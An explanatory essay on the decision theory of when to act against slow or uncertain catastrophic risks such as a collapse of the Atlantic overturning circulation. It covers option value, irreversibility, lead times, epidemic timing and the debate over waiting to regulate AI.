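# When to act on a slow or uncertain catastrophic risk

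## The choice between acting now and waiting

Choosing when to intervene against a catastrophic risk is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It arises when a danger could be very large, nobody knows whether or when it will happen, and acting against it requires sacrifices. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a present-day example. These ocean currents carry warm water north from the tropics and keep northern Europe's winters mild, but fresh meltwater from Greenland could shut them down. A collapse would last for hundreds to thousands of years and cut the land available for growing wheat and maize by more than half, according to Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* (April 2026).

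Nobody has a reliable date for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) derives one from statistical early-warning signals and gives a 95 percent confidence range of 2037 to 2109, provided that its model is approximately correct. In June 2026, 61 experts met to review the evidence and broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken. They also agreed that early-warning signals of this kind are not yet reliable for the real ocean, and that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate a man-made weakening from natural variation (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, 2026). *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) cites a set of ten climate-model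 runs in which the circulation collapsed in two. That suggests a probability of 20 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent and doesn't account for possible errors in the model.

Governments have responded differently to this evidence. Iceland has declared the possible collapse a national security concern and is working on a disaster-preparedness policy (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025, *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse*). Its climate minister told Withers and Jacobsen that the country "cannot afford to wait for definitive, long-term research before acting". Norway wanted new research before deciding whether to classify the collapse as a security risk. Britain pointed to scientific reports that an abrupt collapse this century is unlikely, and put more than £81 million into research on when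 the Earth's climate systems might reach a point of no return.

Iceland is acting now, while Norway and Britain are waiting to decide. A government could also choose never to act because it thinks the risk is too small or the remedy too expensive. Waiting and never acting look the same from the outside during the wait, but new findings could persuade only a waiting government to act.

### Terms

An intervention is a costly step that reduces the chance or severity of a catastrophe. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions lowers the chance that the Atlantic circulation collapses. Iceland's planning for food, energy and shipping would make a collapse less damaging, but no less likely. A step or outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo it later, or only at great cost. A collapsed ocean current is irreversible on any timescale that matters to a government. A preparedness plan is easy to drop, though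 the money already spent is lost. A law that an industry has built its factories around is somewhere in between.

A threshold is a level, often unknown, beyond which nobody can prevent the catastrophe. Climate scientists speak of a tipping point. *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* defines this as a critical value of some outside forcing, beyond which a small further change can move the system from one equilibrium to another.

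Harm can arrive long after a system crosses the threshold that makes it unavoidable. *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, published by the Croatian news site tportal in July 2026, relays a *New Scientist* report on 21 simulations of the Atlantic circulation. They gave a 10 percent chance that collapse is already unavoidable even if emissions peaked in 2025, and a 23 percent chance on a more realistic course of Greenland melting. Full collapse came an average of 84 years after the threshold was crossed. A Met Office scientist cautioned that the model has limitations and that other models need to check the result. But if the lag is even roughly right, a government that waited to see the collapse before acting would be decades too late to prevent it.

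The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write $\lambda(t)$ for the hazard rate and $S(t)$ for the probability that nothing has happened by time $t$. Over a short interval $dt$, that probability shrinks by $\lambda(t)S(t)\,dt$. Adding up the shrinkage over a whole period gives $S = e^{-H}$, where the cumulative hazard $H$ is the total (strictly, the integral) of the hazard rate over the period. The probability of catastrophe within the period is therefore

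$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

At a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, $H$ over a year is 0.12 and $P$ is about 11 percent. $P$ is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can strike in a later month only if it hasn't already struck. Over ten years $H$ is 1.2 and $P$ is about 70 percent, so a monthly risk that sounds tolerable can make a catastrophe more likely than not. Conversely, a 20 percent chance over 75 years means an $H$ of about 0.22, or 0.3 percent a year if the hazard rate is constant. For the Atlantic circulation it presumably isn't constant, since meltwater keeps coming. Where a risk has a threshold, the event to count is the crossing, because intervening after that point can soften the catastrophe but can't stop it.

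A stopping rule determines whether to act now or keep waiting, using only what people have observed so far. The term comes from the mathematics of gambling, where a player decides after each round whether to quit. Here, "stopping" means ending the wait and acting. One example is "Intervene once the measured flow has stayed a fifth below its 2004 level for five years", though it isn't necessarily a good rule. "Intervene one year before the threshold" doesn't qualify, because people who don't know the threshold can't tell when that year has come.

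### Slow, uncertain and fast-changing risks

People who argue about timing often have different kinds of risk in mind, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

The harm from a slow risk builds up gradually. *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (Nursimulu, 2015) describes risks whose development is barely noticeable at first, or to non-experts, but which may end in an abrupt change of regime. A slow build-up therefore doesn't indicate how much time is left. The debate over a slow risk is about what accumulates during the wait and whether there is a threshold ahead.

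An uncertain risk may not exist at all, so the case for waiting depends on whether further research could change anyone's decision. If it could, waiting has an option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Research is not a reason to wait if every plausible result would lead to the same decision, even if it is good science.

A fast-changing risk shifts in nature while people are observing it, and new technologies are the usual example. The International Risk Governance Council (2015) describes the risks of new technologies as generally unanticipated and poorly understood, unlike threats that follow known patterns, such as geophysical ones, or risks that analysts can predict within a margin of error, such as demographic ones. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), whose cases run from climate to artificial intelligence,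 lists low initial information and repeated change over time as separate features of an emerging technology. More study fixes the lack of information but doesn't obviously solve the problem of change, since a careful two-year study may describe a system that nobody uses by the time the study appears. The argument over a fast-changing risk is therefore about whether findings stay true long enough to act on, and some people claim that such a technology never settles at all.

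A risk can belong to more than one kind. The collapse of the Atlantic circulation is both slow and uncertain, but the physics of the ocean has not changed since 2004, so another twenty years of measurements would add to the first twenty. Artificial intelligence is the main current case of a risk that is both uncertain and fast-changing. Old measurements of it become somewhat less useful as new systems replace the ones researchers measured.

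### Too early and too late

Someone who acts too early spends resources on an unnecessary intervention, targets the wrong problem, or fixes rules in place that later knowledge would have improved. Waiting too long means suffering the catastrophe, and perhaps also spending resources on a useless intervention.

Decision theorists compare the two errors using expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same expected value as the certain loss of 100.

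Suppose that an intervention costs $C$, that it works, and that without it a catastrophe with probability $p$ would cause a loss $L$. Acting now costs $C$ whether or not the danger is real. Never acting costs $pL$ on average. Acting now is therefore better than never acting when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the loss is a hundred times the cost of the intervention, a probability above 1 percent is enough to justify acting. If the intervention works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 percent.

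The case for waiting depends heavily on how much larger the loss from a catastrophe would be than the cost of an unneeded intervention. Suppose that the intervention costs $C$ and would work equally well this year or next, but that waiting a year carries an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting can save at most $C$, if it turns out that no intervention was needed. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100C$, the expected loss from waiting is $11C$, and no research result could make the wait worthwhile. If the loss would be only $5C$, the expected loss is about half of $C$, and waiting could be worthwhile if the year's research had a good chance of showing that the danger was imaginary.

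Acting too late is usually worse than acting too early, because the harm from acting early is limited and the harm from acting late often isn't. How much harm a delay does depends on whether the damage stops when its cause does. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes a common pattern in which control lags behind a harmful activity and then catches up. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up, for example. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The controls came too late for a great many people but still protected others. The article counts this pattern as a success only "if nature is sufficiently forgiving", meaning that the environment under strain doesn't suddenly collapse,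 as it would past a threshold.

Acting early can also kill people. The same article describes nuclear power as the leading example in the 1970s of a catastrophic risk that could not be assessed. Chernobyl, by far the worst civilian reactor accident, killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. That is less than a third of the number of Americans killed by coal in 2010 alone. Where fear of reactors kept coal plants running, the precaution against nuclear accidents added to the deaths from coal.

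The precautions inside the reactors were not wasted, though, as the article credits much of the safety record to redundant equipment, training and close monitoring. Interventions are generally hard to judge afterwards because a prevented catastrophe leaves the same record as one that was never coming. Acting too late is much easier to recognise, but governments don't necessarily lean towards acting early. The article cites an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that fisheries and similar resources are systematically over-exploited because political pressure favours optimistic interpretations of uncertain science.

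### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic statement of the timing problem for technology comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects and be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harmful effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

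Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but cars are hard to change because so much else depends on them. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment, and it is worse for some technologies than for others. Genus and Stirling describe his finding that long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on special infrastructure all make mistakes slower and more expensive to correct. He applied these criteria to nuclear power and the American space shuttle, among other cases.

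Taken literally, the dilemma implies that a technology can never be controlled, which is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks* objects to the first half of the argument on the grounds that a new technology need not cause a new kind of harm. A new engine still burns fuel and emits gases whose chemistry is familiar, so regulators can foresee part of the damage before they understand the engine. The dilemma is most severe when the harm comes about in a new way, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability with many uses.

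Collingridge held that people deciding about a young technology are in a state of ignorance, where they can't list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them, so he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. If he was right, nobody can fill in the $p$ and the $L$ in the inequality above, and expected value can't guide the decision when acting is easiest. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it quickly and at little expense.

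Croy replies that following this advice requires the forecasts that Collingridge ruled out. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, for monitoring among other things, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for a kind of pollution that nobody had anticipated. Knowing that some mistakes will happen also doesn't show that they will be bad enough to justify the expense. Someone in complete ignorance has no reason to favour the correctable option over any other.

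This seems right, but Croy also points out that complete ignorance is rare. Engineers could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could foresee those of the car in 1908. With most technologies, people can predict some consequences with some reliability. When knowledge is still very limited, Croy recommends developing several alternatives at once and making sure that some of them are easy to reverse. It is unclear how long this period lasts. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late".

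## What waiting is worth when more will be learned

Keeping a choice open usually means giving something up, so it helps to know what the open choice is worth. Economists began to work this out in the 1970s for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that people could develop but never restore. If people may later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has extra value, because they can still develop it later but can't undo development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a Paris ring road that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often.

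This extra value is a form of option value called "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn more.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. Prevention costs 20 and always works. If the danger is real and nobody prevents it, the catastrophe costs 400. Acting now costs 20 and never acting costs 40 on average, so acting now is the better of the two.

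A government that waits until it knows whether the danger is real pays for prevention only if it is. The chance of that is one in ten, so waiting costs 2 on average. Learning the truth before deciding is therefore worth 18, provided nothing goes wrong during the wait.

Now let $h$ be the probability that a real danger strikes during the wait. If it does, the government loses 400 instead of paying 20. The expected cost of waiting becomes

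$$0.1\,[\,400h + 20(1-h)\,] = 2 + 38h$$

Acting now still costs 20, so it is better only when $h$ exceeds 18/38, or about 47 percent. If the catastrophe would cost 4,000, waiting costs $2 + 398h$ and the break-even value of $h$ falls to about 4.5 percent. If a real danger has a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, $h$ reaches 4.5 percent in less than five months and 47 percent after a little over five years.

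Bernanke (1980) concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of what the firm would learn. In the example, the loss from deferring is $38h$ and learning is worth 18.

Delay is worth nothing here unless the government learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing, it still has to pay for prevention at the end, and it has run the risk while waiting. Its expected cost is then $20 + 38h$, which is worse than acting now for any $h$ above zero. Postponing a payment does save interest, and Phelan's *Timing and Scope of Emission Reductions for Airborne Particulate Matter* shows that this can justify delaying a pollution policy even when the future is certain. That saving doesn't depend on learning, so it is separate from option value.

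Option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk either. The calculation above only averages costs, as a risk-neutral decision-maker would, and the results of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry also hold for a risk-neutral society. Phelan traces an older idea with the same name to Weisbrod's 1964 discussion of preserving national parks for later generations who may want to visit them. Economists later attributed that kind of option value to risk aversion.

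The term is also ambiguous in another way. Traeger (2014) explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if one waits, while option value in investment theory is the net value of waiting, including the value of what is learned. In the example, the value of learning is 18 and the net value of waiting is $18 - 38h$. An argument for delay that cites only the 18 omits the risk of waiting.

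The example favors waiting because it assumes that the government is certain to learn the truth by the end of the wait. Suppose instead that it learns the truth only with probability $r$, and pays for prevention at the end if it still doesn't know. Waiting then costs $20 - 18r + 38h$. If $r$ is one half, the break-even value of $h$ falls by half, to about 24 percent.

Findings can also be wrong. Suppose a study never raises a false alarm but misses one real danger in ten. After it gives the all-clear, the danger still has about a 1.1 percent chance of being real. If the catastrophe would cost 400, the expected loss is 4.4, so the government can reasonably skip prevention. If it would cost 4,000, the expected loss is 44, and the government should pay the 20 for prevention whatever the study finds. For a very large loss, research has to be extremely reliable before it is worth waiting for.

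### Two irreversibilities

In Arrow and Fisher's wilderness example, only development is irreversible, but a policy against a risk usually involves two kinds of irreversibility. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) points out that adopting a policy spends money that can't be recovered, on things like scrubbers for coal plants, which is a reason to wait. But damage to the environment may also be permanent, and avoiding it is a reason to act now. Pindyck calls this a "sunk benefit" of acting early.

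He illustrates the conflict with a country that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the stock decays each year. A policy to end the emissions costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. With a discount rate of 4 percent, ending the emissions is worth $2.5 billion, so a conventional cost-benefit analysis favours acting now. But in ten years the country will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year, with equal odds. The policy is worth its cost only if that figure is above $16, so there is an even chance that the country will find the policy is not worth adopting.

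The table compares what the country saves on average by waiting ten years with the extra pollution damage it suffers, in billions of dollars.

| Assumptions | Saving from waiting | Damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays at 1 percent a year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Damage per ton is $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |
| Both of these changes | 1.33 | 0.99 | Wait |
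| 90 percent of the policy's cost is recoverable | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |

Acting now becomes the better choice when the pollution lasts longer or the policy is easier to undo. If the range of possible damage widens while its average stays the same, waiting looks better, even though the worst outcome is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the damage turns out to be high, the country adopts the policy whether it waited or not. The country regrets acting early only if the damage turns out to be low, and a wider range makes that regret greater.

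The same thing happens in the earlier example if the danger is ten times less likely and ten times worse, with a probability of 1 percent and a loss of 4,000. The expected loss is still 40, and the break-even for $h$ rises slightly, from 47 to 50 percent. The break-even fell to 4.5 percent earlier because the expected loss had risen tenfold. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine whether to act or wait.

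The share of the cost that a government can recover matters much more. If it could get back 90 percent of its 20 after learning that the danger was imaginary, acting now would cost 3.8 on average, which is better than waiting whenever $h$ is above about 5 percent. This is a strong argument for laws that are easy to revise.

Pindyck also solves a version in which the country can adopt the policy at any time and the cost of pollution fluctuates by about 20 percent a year. Even though the pollutant never decays, the country should wait until the expected benefits are more than twice the policy's cost. Damage in this model rises smoothly with the amount of pollution, with no threshold at which further delay becomes catastrophic, so the factor of two shouldn't be applied to a risk like the collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

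*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) presents a later model of the same kind, in which the decision-maker doesn't know whether the cost of pollution is trending up or down. The decision-maker watches the costs fluctuate and keeps updating the probability that the trend is upward. The best rule is to act as soon as that probability passes a threshold, which rises over time. As in Pindyck's model, the information is free, because anyone can observe the costs while the pollution continues.

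The legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates serious harm from irreversible harm, which discussions of precaution often conflate. Seriousness is the size of the loss, $L$. Irreversibility concerns what people can still do once they know more. A severe flood is serious, but a town can still build defences against the next one. The extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible, though the loss may be small. Seriousness justifies spending more on prevention, and irreversibility justifies deciding sooner, while prevention is still possible. Both reasons apply to a catastrophe beyond a threshold, which is serious and irreversible.

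### When expected learning calls for more prevention

The prospect of learning more can be a reason to do more prevention now, as well as a reason to put it off. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that use a product which may turn out to be toxic. The harm depends on how much they use in total, so using less today is a form of prevention. Both societies face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to find out more about the toxicity. The paper asks whether that society should use less of the product now than the other.

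The prospect of learning more has two opposite effects on how much of the product a society should use now. A society that will know more can adjust its later use to the facts. This makes it better off on average, so it has less reason to sacrifice today. But its future also becomes more variable, because its later use will depend on what scientists find, and people who are anxious about an uncertain future respond by holding back now.

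Which effect is larger depends on people's preferences. Risk aversion is the dislike of gambles. Prudence, a concept that the economist Kimball introduced in 1990, is the tendency to save more when the future becomes less certain. If $v(x)$ is the well-being that people get from consuming an amount $x$, and primes denote successive derivatives, the two measures are

$$A = -\frac{v''}{v'}, \qquad P = -\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

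where $A$ is absolute risk aversion and $P$ is absolute prudence. Gollier and colleagues show that expected learning calls for more prevention today only if $P > 2A$, that is, if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

Economists often assume that $v' = x^{-\gamma}$, where the constant $\gamma$ is relative risk aversion. Then $A = \gamma/x$ and $P = (\gamma+1)/x$, and the condition reduces to $\gamma < 1$. This means that if someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar must still be worth more than half as much as before. If it is worth exactly half as much ($\gamma = 1$), the two effects cancel and the prospect of learning makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100, so the data don't establish which effect is larger. The condition also isn't always sufficient, but it is for certain families of preferences, for small risks, and for risks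 with only two possible levels of harm.

These results assume that society can always cut its later use as far as it wants. If society can't remove the product from the environment faster than the product decays, it has another reason to use less today, since it might get bad news when too much has already built up. In a simulation with $\gamma = 0.5$, better information cuts today's use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if society can't remove the product. With $\gamma = 2$, the irreversibility and the preferences have opposite effects, so better information can either raise or lower today's use.

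The type of irreversibility also matters. According to Gollier and colleagues, Kolstad found in 1996 that early precaution was not the best policy in a model where society couldn't relax its emission controls once it had imposed them. Such controls are an example of the sunk cost Pindyck describes. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the tendency to preserve flexibility holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

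Gollier and colleagues present their condition as an economic interpretation of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone protection. Their result is narrower, because it addresses only whether the prospect of learning is an additional reason for prevention. A society with $\gamma = 2$ may still have good reasons to use less of the product today if it is probably dangerous.

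### Waiting to pass AI laws

Option value has become an argument against regulating artificial intelligence early. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that waiting is often the best response to a widening gap between AI and the law. Regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more, much as a company can postpone an investment. On this view, they should weigh a new regulation's immediate benefits against the flexibility they give up by adopting it.

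Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 relevant US federal regulations, standards and other documents, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. He acknowledges that waiting leaves companies unsure what rules they will face.

This argument applies well to many of the harms that AI bills address. If a hiring program discriminates against some applicants, a court can award them damages, and a rule passed next year will still protect later applicants. A badly drafted rule might do more harm in the meantime. In the example's terms, $L$ is modest and most of the loss can still be avoided later.

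For a catastrophic risk, it is much less clear that the option to act later stays open. The investor Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that making a decision in stages doesn't always create an option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a meaningful decision still to make. A legislature that waits keeps its legal power to pass an AI law. But its downside isn't limited if a catastrophe may happen first, and it has less to decide once a technology has become entrenched, as cars did. Rinehart counts the flexibility that regulators lose by acting, but not the irreversible harm that acting might prevent, which is Pindyck's sunk benefit.

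He anticipates the objection that the risks are too high to wait. He answers that existing tools are robust, that speculative risks are a matter for federal law rather than hurried state laws, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". His point about state laws concerns who should act, and could equally support passing a federal law now. Existing tools are useful, but lawsuits and recalls mostly begin after someone has noticed a harm. These tools make waiting safer only if the early harms are small enough to survive and similar enough to the catastrophe to warn of it.

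The necessary information is also unlikely to arrive unless someone acts. Ordinary use of AI reveals some problems through complaints and court cases, but a company's internal test results may never become public unless the company chooses to publish them or a law requires it to. Detection is itself an intervention, since someone has to pay for monitoring and have access to the systems. If detection matters as much as Rinehart thinks, legislators have a reason to pass a bill that requires testing or incident reporting, even while they postpone one that prescribes how companies must build their systems.

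### Small trials

A decision-maker who isn't ready to commit can spend resources on learning more. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI and may therefore profit from its adoption, models this choice for a company that could install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. The model is about when to adopt a technology rather than when to intervene against a risk, but the reasoning about learning is similar.

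The model has two periods, and AI improves by an unknown amount between them. A company that installs a system now pays a cost it can't recover, earns money at once, and gets only part of the later improvement. A company that waits sees how much AI has improved and then decides. A company can also run a pilot, which costs a little and earns nothing directly. The company learns how to use AI from the pilot, which makes a later system worth more, but it can still decide not to install one.

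A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. Greater uncertainty about AI makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable, because the company can invest after good outcomes and decline to after bad ones. Greater uncertainty doesn't change the value of installing a system now, which depends only on the average improvement.

In one of Tewari's numerical cases, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as good, and a system installed today would get a fifth of the improvement. Piloting is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and installing now −0.098. If today's system would get four fifths instead, installing it now would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. These numbers are illustrative, and Tewari doesn't estimate them from real companies.

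In the model, rapid progress can also be a reason to delay a commitment. If a system installed today would miss most of the later improvement in AI, then expecting faster improvement raises the value of waiting more than the value of installing now. The equivalent for a regulator would be a detailed law written for today's systems that couldn't be adapted to later ones. This supports part of Rinehart's case, but faster progress also makes the skills gained from a pilot more valuable, so it is a poor reason for doing nothing.

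Tewari makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for catastrophic risks: the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, and nothing terrible can happen between the two periods. The original example can be adjusted for both. Suppose that passive waiting has a 25 percent chance of revealing whether the danger is real, and that a trial costing 2 raises this to 75 percent. Let $h$ be the chance that the catastrophe strikes during the wait if the danger is real. Passive waiting then costs $15.5 + 38h$ on average, and the trial costs $8.5 + 38h$. Acting now is better than passive waiting when $h$ exceeds about 12 percent, but better than the trial only when $h$ exceeds about 30 percent.

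A trial of this kind might require a few companies to report incidents, or let outside experts test one type of system. Its results must be able to change the decision, and the government needs to set a date or result at which it will decide. Tewari warns that a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense. The trial itself also doesn't reduce the danger while it runs. If the catastrophe would cost 4,000, postponing prevention for the trial is justified only when $h$ is below about 3 percent.

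## Risks that build up while one waits

In the two-period example, waiting carried a fixed chance of disaster, and prevention cost the same and worked equally well before and after the wait. But many risks get worse during the wait. The cause of the harm may accumulate, leaving more to undo. The remedy may take so long to work that it has to start before the danger is visible. A government may also have crossed, without noticing, a threshold past which it can no longer prevent the catastrophe.

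### Accumulating stocks

Many harms depend on a stock, a quantity that builds up over time, rather than on the flow that feeds it. The warming effect of greenhouse gases depends on how much of them is in the atmosphere, and each year's emissions add to that amount. Even when emissions are falling, the amount keeps rising as long as more gas enters the atmosphere than leaves it, just as a bathtub keeps filling while more water flows in than drains out.

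Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, put emissions at about twice the rate at which greenhouse gases leave the atmosphere. For every unit that leaves each year, about 2 enter. Cutting emissions by a quarter would reduce the inflow to 1.5 units, so the amount in the atmosphere would keep growing, at half its former pace. Emissions would have to fall by half to stop the growth.

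Suppose emissions exceed removal by 1 unit a year, and a government then cuts emissions by a further 0.1 units each year while removal stays constant. The stock keeps rising for ten years after the cuts begin and gains 5 units, as much as in five years without cuts. Each year of delay before the first cut adds another unit to the peak.

In experiments by Sterman and Booth Sweeney, most of the participants, who were graduate students at MIT, believed that the concentration of greenhouse gases could level off while emissions stayed above removal. This belief violates the conservation of matter, as would believing that a bathtub that fills faster than it drains will never overflow.

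The error matters because it makes waiting look safe. Surveys at the time found that most Americans considered climate change a serious risk but thought large emission cuts could wait until there was more evidence of harm. Waiting would be reasonable if the harm stopped soon after people cut emissions, as someone who thinks the stock follows the flow would expect.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that this misconception may explain the low support for cuts better than impatience or uncertainty about the harm. The experiments are good evidence that the misconception is common, because MIT students should be less prone to it than most people. They are weaker evidence about why the public prefers to wait, since someone can understand the bathtub and still want to wait because the cuts are expensive and research might show they are unnecessary.

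### The lead-time rule

The response lag is the time between the decision to intervene and the intervention's effect on the risk. Legislators need time to pass a law, and companies need time to comply with it. If the danger is growing exponentially, even a moderate lag means that intervention has to start while the danger still looks small.

Suppose that a quantity doubles every $d$ months and becomes dangerous at level $X$. When it is $m$ months away from $X$, it still has $m/d$ doublings to go, so it stands at $X \cdot 2^{-m/d}$. If the response takes $L$ months, people have to start at least $L$ months ahead. The latest safe starting level is therefore

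$$x_{\text{start}} = X \cdot 2^{-L/d}$$

The table shows this level as a fraction of the dangerous one.

| Doubling time | 24-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 6 months | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 4 months | 1/64 | 1/8 |

If a quantity doubles every four months and a response takes 24 months to take effect, someone who starts responding at half the dangerous level will see the quantity reach that level in four months and 32 times that level by the time the response takes effect. To take effect in time, the response has to start by 1/64 of the dangerous level, when there may be no harm to see. "Wait until it starts to look serious" is therefore a poor rule for deciding when to act on this kind of risk.

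The rule gives the latest starting date, which isn't necessarily the best one. It also assumes that growth stops completely once the response takes effect. If the response only slows the growth, people have to start earlier. Any delay in noticing that the trend has changed adds to $L$. A six-month delay would lower the starting level in the fastest case from 1/64 to about 1/181.

Misjudging the growth rate can do more damage than misjudging the dangerous level. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and the response takes 24 months to work. If the dangerous level is half of what planners think, they start four months late. If they know the dangerous level but think the doubling time is six months, they start when the quantity is at 1/16 of that level. They then have only 16 months, and the quantity reaches four times the dangerous level before the response works.

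Shortening the lag is often the cheapest way to keep the option of waiting. Cutting it from 24 months to 12 raises the starting level in the fastest case from 1/64 to 1/8, which gives people another year to learn whether the danger is real. A government can shorten the lag by drafting a law, training inspectors or buying equipment before it decides whether to intervene. Most of this work is cheap compared with the intervention, and the government can abandon it if the danger turns out not to be real.

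### An epidemic intervention at the wrong time

Starting early is risky when an intervention can last only a short time. People tolerate a lockdown for a few weeks or months, and a lockdown that ends before the epidemic has really begun leaves almost everyone still susceptible. This is an exception to the lead-time rule, under which an early start is safe, if perhaps expensive.

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, find that the best time-limited intervention is full suppression, which stops all transmission while it lasts, if the intervention is shorter than a critical duration. In the standard epidemic model, the effect of such an intervention depends on when it starts.

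Suppose that each infected person initially infects three others and stays infectious for ten days on average. If nobody intervenes, 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak. The authorities can stop all transmission once, for 20 days, during which about 86 percent of the people infected at the start recover. If a share $I$ of the population is infected when they begin, the model gives a second peak of

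$$0.30 - 0.86\,I$$

If the authorities start early, a large second peak follows, while starting late allows a large first one. The higher peak is as low as possible when the two are equal, which happens if the authorities begin with 16 percent of the population infected.

| Start of the intervention | Infected at the start | Second peak | Worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week early | 6% | 25% | 25% |
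| Best date | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| One week late | 28% | 6% | 28% |
| Never | – | – | 30% |

Starting an intervention a week early or late loses most of the benefit, but starting late is worse. The early start achieves about a third of the possible reduction in the peak, and the late start about an eighth. An intervention that starts eleven days late doesn't reduce the peak at all, because the peak has already passed. An extremely early one doesn't reduce it either, but delays it by about a month, giving hospitals time to prepare.

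These figures are based on the assumptions that everyone mixes with everyone else, that suppression is perfect, and that only the peak matters. A more important assumption is that the authorities get one attempt of fixed length. If they could extend the intervention or repeat it, starting early would mostly cost money. The case against acting too early is therefore strongest when an intervention uses up something hard to replace, such as the public's patience.

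### A threshold that may already be behind us

An uneventful past is reassuring only if catastrophes follow quickly from their causes. Some economic models assume that the catastrophe happens as soon as a stock crosses an unknown threshold, so every level already reached must be safe. Others assume that the catastrophe will happen eventually and people can only delay it or make it less severe. Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026) presents a model that includes both as special cases.

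In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of infected people. Letting the stock rise brings benefits, but crossing an unknown threshold sets off a catastrophe that strikes after a random delay. The planner can observe the catastrophe but not the crossing. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. After the ice first cracks, the skater can still turn back, and the harm when the ice breaks depends on the distance to shore.

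They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier actions have already set off the catastrophe, given that it hasn't struck yet. Suppose that the stock jumped to its present level $t$ years ago, that the jump had a probability $F$ of crossing the threshold, and that a catastrophe, once set off, has a constant hazard rate $\alpha$. The legacy $\pi$ is then

$$\pi = \frac{F e^{-\alpha t}}{1 - F + F e^{-\alpha t}}$$

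The numerator is the probability that the stock crossed the threshold and the catastrophe is still to come. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the stock never crossed the threshold.

If $F$ is 20 percent and the average delay is 20 years, then 20 years without a collapse lower the legacy to about 8 percent, and 60 years lower it to about 1 percent. If the average delay is 84 years, as in the Atlantic simulations described earlier, 20 years without a collapse lower the legacy only to about 16 percent.

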